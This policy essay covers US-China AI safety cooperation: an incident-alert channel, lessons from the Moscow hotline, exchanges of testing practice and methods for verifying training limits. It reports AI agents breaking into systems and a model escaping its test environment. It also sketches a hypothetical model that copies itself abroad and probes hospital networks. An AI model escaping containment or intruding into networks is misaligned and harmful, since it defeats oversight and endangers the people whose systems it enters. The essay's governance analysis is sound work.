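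The governments differ more on the dialogue's purpose. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement mentions neither subject. Foreign minister Wang Yi has instead called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

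EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The leaders still agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump gave no details of them.

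The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that a human must be involved before AI launches any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The Commerce Department announced its rule on chips in foreign data centres on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding. The meeting went ahead despite the rule, so China was at least willing to keep talking while the United States tightened its controls. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

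### What exists of the channel so far

Bessent has described a direct line on which either government could promptly tell the other about a serious incident involving one of its own models. He gave no start date in remarks that the Treasury released on 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the line, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning. There is no public sign that either government has used the line. It's also unclear whether officials held the dialogue's promised November meeting separately from the leaders' talks in Shenzhen.

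The trigger will be the hardest of these details to settle. Three incidents from the summer of 2026 show why:

- In June an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public. The company was training and evaluating the model internally, and it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.
- In July about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.
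- In August Kimi K3 reportedly escaped from an outside researcher's test environment.

Under the system Bessent described in September, governments would report only threats to the other country's national security. Probably none of these three cases would qualify, and a rule that narrow could delay a warning until the damage was done. Requiring governments to report every model that acted outside its permitted systems would cover all three, but it could produce so many warnings that officials stopped reading them.

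Anyone can run an open-weight model like Kimi K3, so China's government could not have reported the model's escape unless the researcher had told Moonshot. For open-weight models, the duty to warn should fall on the country where the model was running, since officials there can question the person who ran it.

A workable rule might require notice within 24 hours if a model has entered computers in another country without permission and its developer cannot confirm that it has stopped. The governments could discuss lesser incidents at their regular meetings. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has called for designated contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures. Sun argues that the channel requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable,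 not strategic trust.

### A warning from Beijing, step by step

Suppose engineers at an AI company in Hangzhou find on a Monday morning that an unreleased model has escaped its test environment. It used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, copied part of its own code to rented servers abroad, and has begun probing the networks of American hospitals. Five hand-offs separate those engineers from the hospitals:

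| Hand-off | What could stop the warning |
|---|---|
| Engineers to the company's managers | The engineers mistake the escape for an ordinary fault, or hope to fix it quietly |
| Company to a Chinese ministry or regulator | The managers fear punishment or bad publicity, or conclude that no rule requires a report |
| Ministry to the national leadership | Officials lack the expertise to judge the danger, or pass the report to the wrong office |
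| Beijing to Washington | Leaders want to protect a secret, or fear giving the U.S. government grounds for sanctions |
| Washington to American hospitals | The recipient doubts the message, classifies it or does not know whom to call |

If each hand-off independently had an 80% chance of success, the warning would reach the hospitals about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 95% each, it would get through 77% of the time. The governments can therefore improve the odds by making each hand-off routine or by cutting one out.

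The company might not have to report at all. Since November 2025 Chinese rules have required companies to report larger cybersecurity incidents within hours, but the thresholds depend on harm such as leaked records, outages and financial losses. A model that has only started probing networks may not have caused enough harm to meet those thresholds. Another Chinese rule, from 2021, bars people who find an undisclosed software flaw from giving the details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The engineers could warn the American company that wrote the faulty software, but warning CAISI or the hospitals directly would be risky for them.

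The report could go to several places within the Chinese government. The internet regulator would be an obvious recipient, though it deals mainly with online content and data. The security services might want to keep the flaw secret to exploit it. He Lifeng, who negotiated with Bessent, is responsible for economic policy and would have to hear about the escape from someone else.

Washington has a similar problem, because Bessent leads the talks but the Treasury doesn't test frontier models. Its duty officer would need to reach people at CAISI, the NSA and CISA who could judge the message, and then someone would have to give the hospitals an unclassified version. The most useful details would be the addresses of the rented servers, the flaw the model had used, and whether the company could still shut the model down. If the governments let their technical agencies exchange these details directly,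 hospitals could start blocking the servers while diplomats were still discussing who was responsible.

A warning could help even if it came after the first attack. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, worries that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for a deliberate attack. American investigators who traced the probing to a Chinese company might well suspect the Chinese state. A prompt admission, with logs showing how the model escaped, would give them a reason to consider an accident. But a government could use a false story about an escaped model to excuse a deliberate attack, so investigators would have to compare the logs with their own evidence.

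The United States would face the same choices if an American model broke into a Chinese network. Reporting the break-in would mean telling a rival about a failure at a leading American company, and perhaps about a flaw that American intelligence agencies would like to keep secret.

### What the Moscow–Washington hotline achieved

The best-known precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened that August. It used teleprinters, which gave each side a written text to translate carefully. Staff operated the link around the clock and tested it every hour.

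The hotline could clear up misunderstandings between the United States and the Soviet Union, but it could do little about a real conflict of interests. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israel attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson sent aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin where they were going and why. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war. In 1979, President Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the Soviet troops stayed.

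It also did not make either government admit to an accident. In 1971 the two countries signed a separate agreement to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon, but it did not cover power stations. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told no other country. It announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

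An AI channel without a defined trigger would leave the same gap. The channel also might not work in a crisis. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the U.S. defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

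Regular meetings might help, because officials are probably more likely to take a call from someone they know. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from past dialogues that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them.

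The two governments could start with trained staff on duty at all hours and frequent tests, which made the hotline reliable. They could also rehearse their response to an invented escape twice a year. A rehearsal would show whether a message sent to the Treasury at two in the morning reached a person who understood it, and neither side would have to reveal anything about its real models.

### Comparing ways to test models

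Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices would involve more contact but would not require either side to accept a limit. CAISI and a Chinese institute such as CAICT could each run the same public tests on an open-weight model and compare scores. If the scores differed, the testers could look for the cause in their settings, as members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement have done. They could also compare ways of isolating a model during a test, which would be useful after the escapes of 2026.

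Washington would gain from safer Chinese models, because Americans use them and criminals can use them against American targets. It would also learn which dangers Chinese testers look for. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even these. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends a similarly modest approach, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safeguards without waiting for a treaty.

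Sharing good tests of hacking skill is risky because a developer can also use them to train a model, by letting it attempt the tasks thousands of times and rewarding each success. CAISI should therefore keep its secret tests, such as PortBench, out of any exchange. Sharing methods for containing a model or finding weak safeguards is less risky, and much of this work is already public.

### Turning a promise into a claim that someone can check

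A limit on training or release is harder to agree on because a side that obeys could fall behind a side that cheats. Satellites and chip records can catch some cheating without the other country's help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. Some need little or no access, others need the suspected country's approval, and the rest need special rules for AI hardware. Only methods that depend on consent can show in any detail what a known data centre has been doing.

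Any check needs a precise claim, and a promise to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague to verify. An inspector could, in principle, verify that a company trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or that the model scored below an agreed level on a hacking test before release. Someone would still have to judge whether the limit makes anyone safer, because a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can be dangerous.

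*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. Its twelve authors come from the United States, China and other countries, and they published it five days after the Shenzhen meeting. They group the methods for checking claims into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

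*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) analyses individual methods in more detail. The table groups its main examples under the three approaches, though the match is approximate.

| Approach | Claim it could check | Who or what checks it | What stays secret | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The company ran the agreed tests before release | Inspectors and interviewers, with help from whistleblowers | Weights and data, if inspectors see only selected records | Ready soonest, but people can lie |
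| Proof | This model came from these data and this amount of compute | A trusted computer that repeats parts of the training | Weights and data, if the computer reports only whether the results match | Unsolved problems, especially deliberate deception |
| Infrastructure | These chips did no undeclared training | Features in the chips, or devices attached to them | Raw readings, if the devices report only discrepancies | Much of the hardware does not exist yet or lacks serious testing |

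### How the checks would work

Oversight relies on people, such as inspectors who could visit a developer, read its test records and interview staff separately to see whether their accounts agree. The method is relatively simple and has precedents in arms control. It works less well if only a few loyal employees know about a violation, or if whistleblowers have good reason to fear their own government. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from the state, which would be especially hard in China.

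Inspectors would check a developer's claims about training by repeating some of the calculations. In the dispute over Kimi K3, for example, if Moonshot wanted to show that it had not trained a model on Claude's answers, it could save copies of the model throughout training, together with the code and data for each stage. It would give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of every file in advance, so that they could detect any later changes. The inspectors would then choose some stages at random and repeat them on a computer that both sides trusted. Matching results would be good evidence that the declared data had produced the model. The computer could also search those data for text that seemed to come from Claude.

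Inspectors would not have to repeat the whole run. Imagine a 96-day run on 30,000 chips, divided into 2,000 pieces of about 69 minutes each. If the developer had lied about 5% of the pieces and the inspectors repeated 60 at random, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one lie:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the developer had lied about only two of the 2,000 pieces, the chance of catching it would fall to about 6%. Repeating 60 pieces on a trusted cluster of 3,000 chips, a tenth of the original number, would take about 29 days. A dishonest developer might also design data that passes a partial check, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. The search could also miss Claude's answers if Moonshot had rewritten them.

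Infrastructure checks are meant to detect work the developer did not declare. A chip could record its own activity, a network tap could copy the data that chips send one another, or a power meter could help show how heavily the chips were being used. Inspectors would then compare the chips' total work with the work the developer declared.

The comparison would have to be very accurate. A cluster capable of 10²⁶ operations in 96 days could train DeepSeek's V3 with 4% of its capacity. If the measurements could be wrong by 4%, a developer could hide the training of a model that size within the error. Baker and colleagues sensibly limit their analysis to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. An agreement that tried to cover every model the size of V3 would need far more intrusive checks.

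*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a possible scheme that combines special-purpose devices inside each country's data centres with a separate data centre that both countries verify, where computers could check sensitive information without revealing it. It also predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons. Those obstacles are a problem for the military understanding Bessent announced in November. A drone that waits for a human's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could switch between the two with a software update.

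### How much research remains

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

1. security features inside AI chips
2. network taps
3. sensors that measure, for example, power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, and several together would make cheating much harder. The last three could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but it will probably be possible to evade the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

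The analysis lists a selection of eleven open problems for those first three layers. For example, engineers need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, and a way to tell from network traffic that a cluster did only what its owner declared. They also need tamper-proof enclosures and reliable estimates of how much power a given task should use. Some tasks depend more on industry than on research. Even after someone designs a secure chip, manufacturers have to adopt it and data centres have to buy it, while millions of older chips stay in use.

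Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but a plausible answer is far from a device that has withstood a hostile government's attempts to fool it. They suggest pilot programmes, contests to break proposed systems, and funding from bodies such as AI safety institutes. NIST could run such a contest. AI companies may also support the work. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the U.S. government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

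### Objections to mutual checks

Spying is the most obvious danger. An inspector inside a Chinese data centre could learn how a leading company trains its models, and a network tap would handle data worth stealing. Each government would also suspect the other's equipment, as Beijing already suspects Nvidia's chips.

Engineers can reduce the danger by letting both sides examine the devices and by keeping raw data inside a sealed facility. The computer would release only a simple result, such as whether the declared and measured work matched. This approach is good in theory, but neither government should install such devices in its best data centres before the designs have survived serious attacks. The governments could first try the devices on a small cluster that trains an ordinary model.

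A second worry is false reassurance. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. The convention had no inspection system, so the example also supports having inspections. But a weak check might be worse than none if a known data centre passed and officials relaxed while a hidden one went uninspected. The two countries should therefore keep gathering their own intelligence, and officials should say plainly what each check could miss.

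Arms control gives some reason for optimism. After reviewing three types of nuclear agreement, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with preparation, the problems of checking AI would be no greater than those nuclear inspectors successfully managed. Its recommendations include building an incomplete system early, so that governments can quickly fill the gaps if they later find the political will. The comparison is limited because an inspector can watch workers cut up a missile but can't confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model. Limits on large training runs would be easier to check than promises to give up an existing model.

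Others object that the two countries would not be equally open. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, while the leading American ones do not, but American journalists and courts uncover things that their Chinese counterparts could not. The United States also has a larger number of advanced chips, so a rule that covered every large cluster would expose more American sites than Chinese ones. Negotiators could agree on the same number of inspections for each side, as arms control treaties have done, but they can't extend the protection of American courts to whistleblowers in China.

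Mutual checks could also help a rival catch up, or stop it from doing so. War on the Rocks considers an agreement requiring each country to declare its largest training runs in advance and allow monitoring. Both countries might want this if they expected AI development to continue, thought a small lead would not last, and cared more about avoiding an emergency race than about secrecy. A government that believed a large lead would give it a lasting advantage would have much less reason to agree.

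The Trump administration currently sounds more like the second kind of government. Bessent has said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China might see any cap on training as a way to keep it in second place. Verified limits are therefore unlikely soon, even if the engineering goes well. But testing the equipment on a few hundred chips in each country would cost little, and neither government would have to accept a limit first.
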